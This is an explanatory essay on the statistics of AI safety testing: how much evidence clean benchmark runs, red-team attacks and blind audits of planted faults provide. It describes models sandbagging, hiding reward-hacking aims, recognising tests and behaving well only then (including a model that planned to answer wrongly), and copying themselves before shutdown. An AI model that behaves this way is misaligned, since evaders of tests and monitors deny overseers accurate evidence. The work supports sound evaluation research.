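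The last column gives the number of clean prompts needed to multiply the odds that the system is safe by ten, the same increase as a pass on the strict test gives. If the harm is ten times rarer, about ten times as many prompts are needed. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the number is 460,514.

These clean runs also share the strict test's main weakness. At every rate in the table, a model with the safe rate would finish the longer run without a harm only about 10% of the time, compared with 1% for the unsafe model. A developer whose model causes harm at half the threshold rate should therefore expect some harmful replies. The 458 prompts are enough only if the run happens to be clean, so the developer should plan for more.

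All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, which makes a clean result weaker evidence than the formula implies. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make conclusions from failure-free software tests extremely optimistic.

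### A clean result and a single harm

We can score a run with exactly one harmful reply in the same way. Its likelihood ratio is

(b/a) × [(1 − b)/(1 − a)]ⁿ⁻¹

When b is half of a, the likelihood ratio for a single harm is about half that for a clean result. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio for a single harm is 0.65, which is 0.63 bits against safety. A clean result gives 0.38 bits in favour, so the single harm is stronger evidence. As the harm gets rarer, the evidence from a clean result falls towards zero, while the evidence from a single harm rises towards one bit.

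A clean result and one observed harm are equally strong evidence when the harm occurs at what Kaur calls the crossing rate, which is about 1 in 750 for a test of 520 prompts. The observed harm is stronger evidence if the harm is rarer than that, and the clean result is stronger if it is more common. A longer test has a lower crossing rate, about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 prompts.

Kaur cites this in her defence of benchmarks. She calculates that when the unsafe model's harm rate is 1 in 100, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. Her calculation is correct, but at this rate both results support safety. In 520 prompts, the unsafe model would produce about five harms and the safe one about 2.6, so a run with only one harm fits the safe model better and gives 2.8 bits in its favour. One harm in 520 prompts supports safety whenever the unsafe rate is above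 about 1 in 375. Below that rate, one harm counts against safety, and a clean result outweighs it only in the narrow range between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

A single harmful output matters much more if the claim is that the model cannot produce it at all. If testers reproduce the output using a method with a 1% false positive rate, the odds that the model can produce it rise about a hundredfold. A clean result barely changes those odds, since a model that can produce the output may do so very rarely.

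### The choice of rates to compare

Kaur's figures depend on her decision to compare each harm rate with half that rate. For the same clean result on 520 prompts, other comparisons give very different values:

| Unsafe rate | Safe rate | Bits from a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 7.2 |

If the safe model never causes the harm, a clean result provides 0.75 bits of evidence, which is twice as much as in Kaur's comparison but still weak. An observed harm also becomes much stronger evidence against the model, because a single confirmed case proves that the rate is not zero. It therefore outweighs any clean result, and there is no crossing rate.

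Two reviewers can rank the same test results in opposite orders if they assume different harm rates for a safe model. Suppose one model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, and another gives one harmful reply in 2,100 prompts. If an unsafe model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe model to 1 in 2,000, the clean result is worth 0.38 bits in favour of safety. The run with one harmful reply is worth more, 0.52 bits, because an unsafe model would have produced about two. If a safe model never gives a harmful reply, the clean result is worth 0.75 bits, and the one harmful reply rules out that the second model is safe.

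A claim such as "this model causes the harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses" is false whether the true rate is 1 in 900 or 1 in 3. A clean result is weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 900 but overwhelming evidence against 1 in 3, so its overall strength depends on how plausible the high rates were before the test. If a reviewer initially thought every harm rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, 520 clean prompts would raise the probability of the claim from 0.1% to about 41%, which is more than 9 bits of evidence. Most of that increase comes from ruling out rates above 1%, which few people would expect of a model that its developer had trained to refuse. Kaur's much lower figures are a better guide for a reviewer who already thinks the rate is close to 1 in 1,000.

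### An upper bound on the harm rate

Instead of choosing a pair of rates, a tester can find the highest harm rate h that would still give a clean result on n prompts at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05 for h gives this rate, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. The bound is 0.57%, or 1 in 174, for 520 prompts and 0.14%, or about 1 in 700, for 2,100 prompts. The rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described for medical studies in 1983, approximates this bound well as 3/n.

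Mechanical and electrical engineers have long used the same reasoning. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes how they calculate the number of failure-free runs needed to demonstrate a stated reliability, often for products that are too expensive to test more than a few times.

The 95% describes how often the method is right. If the true rate were above 0.57%, a clean result on 520 prompts would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean the rate is 95% likely to be below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on the prior. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter, two-sided interval, which at 95% confidence would raise the bound for 520 prompts to 0.71%.

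The bound is the same whether the prompts ask for insults or for nerve agents, even though the harms differ in severity. If users sent a million similar requests a day, a harm rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 harmful replies. A model with a lower rate can still cause a serious problem and is likely to pass. By Kaur's figures, a model that causes the harm in 1 in 1,000 uses gets a clean result on 520 prompts 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the model causes the harm in 1 in 10,000 uses.

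### Showing that a capability is absent

Developers face the same problem when they want to conclude from a dangerous-capability test that a model cannot do something. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a test of whether the model's success rate is below a stated threshold. They applied their method to published evaluations and concluded that several widely cited findings that a capability was absent were based on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

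Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after every trial, and stops as soon as it is high enough to conclude that the capability is absent or low enough to conclude that it is present. They report that this gives the same guarantees as a fixed-length test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This helps when each trial is a long task for an AI agent, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare harms. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a 40% reduction would still leave about 27,600 of the 46,049 prompts.

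Stopping early is valid only with a method designed for it. A tester who runs an ordinary significance test after every trial, and stops once the result supports her conclusion, will eventually reach that conclusion even if it is false. The likelihood ratio can be checked after every trial without this problem. If a model has the stated unsafe rate, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 in favour of safety is at most 1 in 20.

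In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to auditors who choose each case based on earlier results. They sometimes reached a statistically sound conclusion after only 20 observations. But they were looking for sizeable groups of inputs on which a system's average performance fell below a target, so 20 observations would not be enough for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses. They also warn that passing a targeted audit shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failure. Concluding that the system has no such failure requires assuming that the strategy would eventually have found it.

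Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities, and each extra test adds another chance of wrongly declaring one absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use standard corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. For 20 capabilities, a 5% limit on the chance of any mistake becomes 0.25% for each test, which doubles the number of clean trials needed for each capability.

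### An audit of eight benchmarks

Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with these standards. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a falsely reassuring clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight have that many. At 1 in 1,000, none has enough, since the largest has 2,100 prompts.

The suites did worse at comparing two models. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons between a model with a harm rate of 1% and one with a rate of 0.5%. A standard statistical test detected the difference 23% of the time with AdvBench, 19% with HarmBench and 59% with the largest suite. To detect it 80% of the time, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. If a company reports a small improvement over its previous model on one of these benchmarks, the difference may be noise.

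The audit used only each suite's prompt count, and Kaur assumed the harm rates from published estimates, which are scarce for the most advanced models. The audit therefore doesn't rank the suites by quality. Two of the eight don't measure how often a model produces harmful material. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

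Kaur writes in her abstract that current benchmarks fall several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic harms. In her table, AdvBench has about a ninetieth of the prompts needed for a tenfold shift when the harm's rate is 1 in 10,000, and about a nine-hundredth when it is 1 in 100,000. The size of the shortfall for a particular harm depends on its true rate, and she does not claim to know the rates for chemical or biological weapons.

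### From test prompts to real use

The upper bound of 0.57% applies to prompts like those in the test, and real users may send very different ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On two measures of similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 when compared with each other but less than 0.06 with the users' queries.

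This is unsurprising, because benchmark authors write prompts to resemble misuse, while most users are not attempting it. A comparison with real attackers' prompts would be more important. Kaur knows of no large public collection of those, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

A clean result puts no limit on the harm rate in deployment without an assumption that links test prompts to real use. Suppose a model is harmful only when people write to it in one language. If 1 in 10,000 test prompts is in that language, a test of 520 prompts will find no harm 95% of the time. If the developer then releases the model in a country where nine in ten users write in that language, it will cause harm in 90% of uses.

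The simplest linking assumption is that the harm is no more common in real use than in the test, so the upper bound applies to real use too. This is plausible for ordinary users if the test consists entirely of harmful requests, but much less plausible for attackers who can study the model and adapt. The model's settings also have to be the same in the test as in real use. Nazeri and colleagues sampled replies to a single prompt at two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's replies are) and found no harmful replies at 0.7 but four at 1.0.

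Interpreting a clean result for an AI agent requires a further assumption, because agents can try again when they fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, who divided a task into four steps and ran the agent ten times from the start of each. Two Gemini models each failed all 40 runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make in deployment while they remained 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task was at most 1%.

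The answer is at least 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof) if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Forty failures are compatible with a success rate of nearly 9% at each step. An agent that has to start again needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 6 in 100,000 at that rate. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its chance of getting them within ten attempts is just under 1%.

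Even these figures depend on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was from the testers' prepared starting points. The 40 failures do not test that assumption, and it could easily be false if the agent learns from its mistakes or finds a route that skips a step.

### Finding rare harms with fewer samples

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the most evidence any single result could provide within a given budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the best possible result for safety is a clean one, so its likelihood ratio sets the ceiling. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, even a clean result cannot double the odds on safety when the harm rate being tested for is below about 1 in 72,000 and the safe alternative is half that rate. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence, not larger benchmarks, to establish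 that such harms are absent.

A stricter scoring rule raises the measured harm rate, so fewer prompts are needed, provided that safe models still break the rule less often than unsafe ones. How much a clean result can prove also depends on the budget. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, or more than three million per model. However, their models were small, and repeated replies to one request are not independent prompts.

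Most benchmarks take only one or a few replies to each prompt, so they don't show how often a harmful reply would appear if someone kept asking. When Angell and colleagues took only the most predictable reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they took 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. Some of that increase may come from scoring errors. An automated judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests, even if every reply were harmless. For very rare harms, the judge's error rate matters as much as the number of samples.

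Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate the probability of a harmful reply from fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity so that it produced harmful replies more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and then corrected for the alteration. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as one thousandth. This technique, called importance sampling, matched estimates that took 10 to 20 times as many samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside reviewers often lack. It can also miss kinds of harm that the original model produces but the unsafe version seldom does, because a small sample will probably not include them.

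In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's probability of drawing out a harmful behaviour, then extrapolated from the highest of these to much larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their method reduces the number of queries needed, but it still relies on the linking assumption that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source.

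### Attack success and evidence

Attackers who adapt to a model's replies may find a rare harm much faster than a fixed set of prompts would. Kaur extends the formula to these attacks by replacing the harm rates with the rates at which the whole attack draws out the harm from unsafe and safe systems. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failed attack has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favour of safety, or 3.17 bits of evidence. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed benchmark would need a clean result on about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

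If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, its failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 in favor of safety, or 0.58 bits. If it succeeded against 90% of both, its failure would provide no evidence. When testers report only the 90%, readers can't distinguish either attack from one that rarely succeeds against safe systems. This is why Kaur rejects attack success, the figure that red-teamers most often report, as a measure of how much a test can prove.

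She says that the evidence depends on the gap between the two success rates, but the number of percentage points between them can be misleading. Treating a fail on the broad or strict test as a successful attack puts them on the same scale:

| Procedure | Success against unsafe systems | Success against safe systems | Likelihood ratio when it fails | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating attack | 90% | 10% | 9 | 3.17 |
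| Undiscriminating attack | 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| Broad test | 60% | 5% | 2.375 | 1.25 |
| Strict test | 97% | 70% | 10 | 3.32 |

Nozick's measure is the gap in percentage points, and the broad test leads on it by 55 to 27. Kaur's formula instead uses the ratio of a safe system's chance of withstanding the attack to an unsafe system's chance, and the strict test leads on that ratio.

These success rates apply to a whole campaign, which may involve many prompts. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each one after reading the last reply, has run one trial. The 90% already includes everything she would try in those probes, so counting them separately would turn 3.17 bits into 317. To get a second trial, testers have to start again with a different attacker or random seed and share nothing from the previous attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in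 their own favour by counting probes as trials.

She chose the 90%, 10% and 85% as illustrations. To get real figures, testers would have to run the same campaign against reference models. Kaur says laboratories often build suitable models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

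## How do we know that a test can tell a safe system from an unsafe one?

Testers can measure how well a test works by trying it on reference models, which they already know to have a particular fault or to lack it. They need two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty models that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags anyway. A model passes if the test doesn't flag it, so

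likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − false-alarm rate)/(1 − hit rate)

The broad test has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, while the strict test has rates of 97% and 70%. A tester who knows only the hit rate can work out the best case by assuming no false alarms. The likelihood ratio is then 1/(1 − hit rate), which is 2.5 for the broad test and about 33 for the strict one. The broad test's actual ratio is close to its best case, but the strict test's many false alarms reduce its ratio to 10.

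Without a measured hit rate, an audit may give only an upper limit on how well a system behaves. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves this for audits that add the failures they uncover to those already known. Suppose an AI agent acts acceptably on 900 tasks and unacceptably on 100, and the auditors catch half of the bad cases. They would count 50 failures and put its success rate at 900/950, or 94.7%, when the true rate is 90%. If they knew they had caught half, they could correct the figure by doubling the count of failures, but otherwise they could say only that the true rate was no higher than 94.7%. The measured rate could also stay level from one model to the next while the true rate fell, if the newer model's failures were harder to catch.

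### Building reference models

To measure a hit rate, researchers first have to make models with a known fault. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models by retraining copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They checked that the training had worked by putting each model through 50 scenarios that should bring out its behaviour and comparing it with the original Llama. Many of the models disclosed their behaviour when asked, which would have made almost any test look good, so the researchers trained them not to.

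The clean reference models should go through similar retraining without the fault. Otherwise a test may pick up traces of the retraining and appear to detect the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found such a trace in their first set of models. In about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, the model finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models given one particular kind of training against confession, and an error in the training data caused the glitch. A test that reacted to the glitch would have had a high hit rate on the affected models for a reason unrelated to their hidden behaviours. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

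Once both sets are ready, someone outside the testing team mixes the models and hides which are faulty. The testers run the test exactly as they would on a real system and give a verdict on every model. The organisers then reveal which models were faulty and count the hits and false alarms.

It takes many faulty models to show that a test rarely misses one. To be 95% confident that a test misses at most 3% of faulty models, as the strict test does, testers would need to run it on 99 faulty models and flag every one. A perfect score on 56 would only show, with the same confidence, that the test misses at most about 5%. Even that assumes the 56 models are independent examples, and four versions of each of 14 behaviours provide less evidence than 56 different behaviours would. Running the test again on the same models doesn't solve this problem, because it only measures how much the results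 vary for those models.

### Why false alarms are harder to measure

Kaur considers the false-alarm rate the harder of the two to estimate, because it requires a model that is actually acceptable. Researchers can plant a fault and confirm that it is there, but they can't confirm that a model has no other faults. The original Llama had some odd behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove, so an auditor might report a real problem that nobody had planted, and it would be a mistake to count that report as a false alarm.

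Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) faced a similar difficulty in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They needed some "clean" models that did not sandbag, meaning conceal an ability during a test. If retraining lowered a model's score, they could not reliably tell whether the model had lost the ability or learned to hide it. They therefore required a clean model to score no more than five percentage points below the original on any task in the exercise. Some models failed this requirement on one task, and the researchers left out those combinations of model and task.

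The false alarm rate also depends on which clean models testers use. A safe model that behaves unusually will probably set off more false alarms than an ordinary one, so testers need clean models that resemble the safe systems they expect to test.

When nobody can measure the false-alarm rate, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on it, which gives a lower bound on the strength of a pass. If testers knew that the strict test flags at most 80% of safe systems, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of at least 0.20/0.03, or about 6.7. The hit rate needs a lower bound instead, because overestimating it makes a pass look stronger than it is.

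### Blind audits of planted faults

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. The model had a hidden aim of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the aim. That is a hit rate of 75%, but with only four teams the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. The exercise also used only this one model, so it included no clean models.

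Sheshadri and colleagues ran many more trials by using an AI agent as the auditor. The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had each model continue a large and varied set of texts. A tool that altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

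These rates depend on both the tool and the auditor using it. In some runs the agent had a simpler version of the best tool, but it never used the tool in two-thirds of those runs. The agent also did slightly worse overall with transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, than with chat alone, because it relied on the transcripts and explored less.

The better tool also depended on the fault, so developers worried about different faults would rank the two tools differently. In 41 of 64 runs with the Petri transcripts, the agent identified models that deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 using chat alone. For models that withheld information to protect animals, the transcripts reduced its successes from 60 of 64 runs to 37.

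We can't turn these hit rates into likelihood ratios, because every model had a planted fault. The agent also had to make ten guesses each time, so it would have named a fault even in a clean model. If it could have answered "no fault" and had kept the same hit rates, that answer would have had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.55 with chat alone and 2.4 with the best tool. Those limits assume no false alarms, but there would probably have been some, since models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have.

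In a study by Taylor and colleagues, a red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two that concealed abilities and three that did not. A separate blue team tried to tell them apart. After 160 person-hours, it had flagged one of the two faulty models and all three clean ones. After another 80 hours, during which it was allowed to retrain the models, it flagged the faulty model it had missed but no longer flagged the other, and it cleared one of the clean models.

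| Exercise | Faulty models | Clean models | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 teams | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat alone | 56 | 0 | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 56 | 0 | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 2 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 2 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

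The second phase gives a likelihood ratio for a cleared model of (1/3)/(1/2), or 0.67, which taken at face value means that being cleared counts slightly against a model. The first phase gives a ratio of zero, as if being cleared proved that a model was faulty. Neither figure is reliable. Clearing one faulty model out of two is compatible with a true clearance rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate such rates.

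The false-alarm rate was probably also higher than it would be for ordinary safe models, because the red team had given two of the clean models harmless habits that looked suspicious. Still, the exercise showed that a team of specialists could miss a faulty model and suspect every clean one.

It also showed why a high hit rate is not enough. Training a model on one correct answer from a task restored both faulty models to full performance on that task. But the same training improved some clean models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A developer who only wants to remove any sandbagging can ignore these false alarms and retrain every model, but they matter to anyone who wants to know which models were sandbagging.

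### From planted faults to real ones

A hit rate on planted faults helps a reviewer only if the test would catch naturally arising faults about as often. Sheshadri and colleagues found that hit rates varied widely even among planted faults. They planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing the behaviour, and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. Averaged across tools, the agent's hit rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination and 22.2% for the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest, but on the hardest no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The behaviours were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers had trained the models. A developer who had tried the best tool only on the easiest models would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on the hardest.

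Natural faults could be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow retraining changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals, whereas a fault that develops over the whole of training may be more diffuse and so harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained the concealment in directly, so the models did not have to reason about it. If a model instead planned to hide an ability, its written reasoning might reveal the plan, although the model might also adapt to the auditors' methods. Detection rates for planted faults may therefore be too high or too low for natural ones, and no single correction would fit every case.

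A test can also fail to predict behaviour in deployment because its tasks differ from real ones. Barnett and Thiergart (*Declare and Justify*, 2024) say a low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if a system would need to be able to do the test task to cause the real harm. They think developers may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, if domain experts understand the routes an attacker could take. They don't see how to justify it for a system acting on its own, which might find a route no human would think of.

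Comparing test results with how released systems behave can only partly answer this question, because developers tend to hold back systems that fail, so deployment records mostly cover systems that passed. From these records, we can count how many of those systems later caused harm and so check the posterior after a pass. But we can't calculate the hit rate, which is the share of unsafe systems that fail the test, because it also depends on the unsafe systems that failed and were never released.

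Sometimes a model passes a safety test because it didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits, 320 for each model, in which a model had opportunities to weaken human control over it. One scenario tested whether a model would copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several comparison models got a perfect score without considering copying themselves, because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A model willing to copy itself would also have passed if it had missed this, so these passes provide almost no evidence about what a more observant model would choose.

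### When a system recognises the test

A system can also pass because it behaves differently under test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from well before modern AI. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that produced lower emissions during official tests than on the road. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to remove those that reproduced quickly, and the organisms evolved to reproduce quickly except during the checks. The organisms show that a system can recognise a test without intending to deceive anyone.

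Recognising a test can also make a language model behave well. In a biology test of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, the documents said that a high score would prevent the model's release. The model planned to get some answers wrong, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and answered correctly. That result gives little evidence of what it would have done if it had not recognised the test.

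We can calculate how much recognition weakens a pass. Let s and u again be the shares of safe and unsafe systems that pass, with u measured on systems that don't recognise the test. Suppose an unsafe system recognises the test with probability r and then behaves like a safe one. It passes with probability s if it recognises the test and u if it doesn't, so its overall chance of passing is rs + (1 − r)u. If L is the original likelihood ratio, s/u, then the new one is

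s/[rs + (1 − r)u] = 1/[r + (1 − r)/L]

The term (1 − r)/L cannot be negative, so the likelihood ratio of a pass cannot exceed 1/r, however good the test would otherwise be. If unsafe systems recognise a test half the time, a pass can at most double the odds that a system is safe.

This can reverse the ranking of the broad and strict tests. A long series of expert attacks looks less like ordinary use than a few short prompts do, so suppose unsafe systems recognise the strict test 60% of the time and the broad test 5% of the time:

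| | Broad test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio without recognition | 2.375 | **10** |
| Chance that an unsafe system recognises the test | 5% | 60% |
| Highest possible likelihood ratio (1/r) | 20 | 1.67 |
| Likelihood ratio with recognition | **2.22** | 1.56 |
| Posterior after a pass (prior 0.5) | **0.69** | 0.61 |

If unsafe systems recognise the broad test 5% of the time, the strict test still ranks higher only if they recognise the strict test less than about 39% of the time. Recognition weakens the evidence from a fail less than the evidence from a pass. If safe systems never fail a test, a single fail proves that a system is unsafe, however often unsafe systems recognise the test.

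Repeating a test may not help if an unsafe system can recognise it. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If it is misaligned, it inserts a security flaw into 1% of its work. After it passes 1,000 tests, the probability that it is misaligned falls from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. They present this as a naive argument, because it assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. If there is also a 5% chance that a misaligned assistant recognises the whole series and writes clean code throughout, an aligned assistant is only about 20 times as likely as a misaligned one to pass all 1,000 tests. The probability that the assistant is misaligned is then still almost 5%, and another million tests of the same kind would barely lower it.

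The result depends on whether an assistant that recognises one test also recognises the others. If it had a separate 5% chance of recognising each test, 1,000 passes would still have a likelihood ratio of about 14,000, since it would fail to recognise most of them. Kaur makes a similar point about combining different kinds of evidence. If a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that strategy, and combining them can't reveal more than the strategy does.

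To use the formula, a tester needs the recognition rate for the system under test. Kaur warns that reference models may be misleading here, because a test can catch a planted fault in a model that doesn't recognise the test and miss the same fault in one that does. Testers can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The share of runs with visible signs is therefore probably lower than the true recognition rate, which makes the limit of 1/r look higher than it is. Kovařík and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models' scores on benchmarks of situational awareness, which includes telling tests from deployment, were significant but not impressive, and they expected the scores to rise.

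One response is to discard the affected runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out any audit in which a judge model found signs of test recognition. How much this helps depends on how many such audits the judge catches. Suppose 60 of 100 audits of unsafe systems involve recognition. If the judge removes 30 of those, recognition still affects 30 of the remaining 70, and the limit on the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 1.67 to 2.3. If the judge removes 54, recognition affects 6 of the remaining 46, and the limit rises to 7.7. So a developer who filters audits this way should also measure how often the judge misses recognition.

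### Whether behaviour alone can show that a system is aligned

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that behaviour under test can never show whether a system is aligned, meaning that it follows its developers' intended aims in every context. His theorem assumes that evaluators see the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that systems can respond to cues correlated with being tested, and that at least two possible systems behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. No result from those tests can distinguish such systems, because each result is equally probable for both and so has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

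The first assumption is true of any real testing, and the second is plausible for language models. The proof depends almost entirely on the third. If two systems behave identically in every test, it follows immediately that the tests can't tell them apart. The proof would also hold for a system that can't recognize tests but causes harm only on a subject nobody tested.

The theorem is correct, but it leaves open how many unsafe systems behave exactly like safe ones under test. If one in a hundred does, a pass can still have a likelihood ratio of up to 100, by the same reasoning as for recognition. If nine in ten do, the limit is 1.1 and testing is nearly useless. Reviewers who disagree about how common such systems are will disagree about how much a pass should raise confidence, and more tests of the same kind won't settle the disagreement. The theorem rules out certainty, which few reviewers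 expect from a test. Santos-Grueiro himself says that his result does not make behavioural tests uninformative.

In the first of Santos-Grueiro's two demonstrations, a simulated agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has guardrails in the tests but only half the time in deployment. One agent always takes the safe path, while another takes a risky shortcut when the guardrails are missing. Across 100,000 test runs, the safe agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risky one 0.008%. In deployment, the safe agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risky one 48.4%. No number of further tests with guardrails would have separated them, but a few tests without guardrails would have. Testers can vary a cue like this when they can guess that it matters.

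For the second demonstration, he trained a small language model to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. It did this perfectly with the original wording, but when he reworded the instructions, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, including one of the 1,440 meant to indicate deployment. The model had apparently learned to respond to particular phrases. This proves that someone can train a model to switch its behaviour on a cue, which is all he claims. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, or whether one would respond to subtler cues.

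Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and deployment. A system can treat the two differently only if it sees something that distinguishes them. For example, if half of a system's tasks are tests and the best possible guess about which ones are tests is right only 55% of the time, the frequency of any behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and real tasks. This is a good reason to make tests realistic, but it offers little protection against rare harms. The limit falls to 1 in 1,000 only if the best possible guess is right no more than 50.05% of the time.

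Santos-Grueiro suggests that evaluators look for evidence beyond behaviour, such as a model's internal activity. The planted-fault studies give this only limited support. Taylor and colleagues found that probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, worked better than reading its answers. But harmless habits in the clean models also triggered the probes, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that examined or altered a model's internals raised the average hit rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. Evidence from inside a model may eventually reveal faults that behaviour can't, but testers will still need to measure its hit rate and false-alarm rate before they can say how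 much a clean result should raise confidence.

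## How much does one more test add to the tests already passed?

The likelihood ratios so far are calculated for each test as if it were the only one. When a system has already passed the broad test, a reviewer needs to know how much a pass on the strict test would add. Among systems that passed the broad test, she divides the share of safe systems that also pass the strict test by the share of unsafe systems that do. This is the conditional likelihood ratio of a pass on the strict test. Multiplying it by the likelihood ratio of a pass on the broad test gives the ratio for both passes together.

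In the simplest case, the two tests are independent given whether the system is safe. Safe systems that passed the broad test still pass the strict test 30% of the time, and unsafe ones still pass it 3% of the time. The conditional ratio is still 10, so the two passes together have a ratio of 2.375 × 10 = 23.75. A reviewer who started with a 0.5 probability that the system is safe ends at 0.96.

A second test adds nothing if it only repeats the first. If testers send the same prompts again and get the same replies, every system that passed once passes again, whether it is safe or not. So the conditional ratio is 1, and the reviewer's confidence stays at 0.70.

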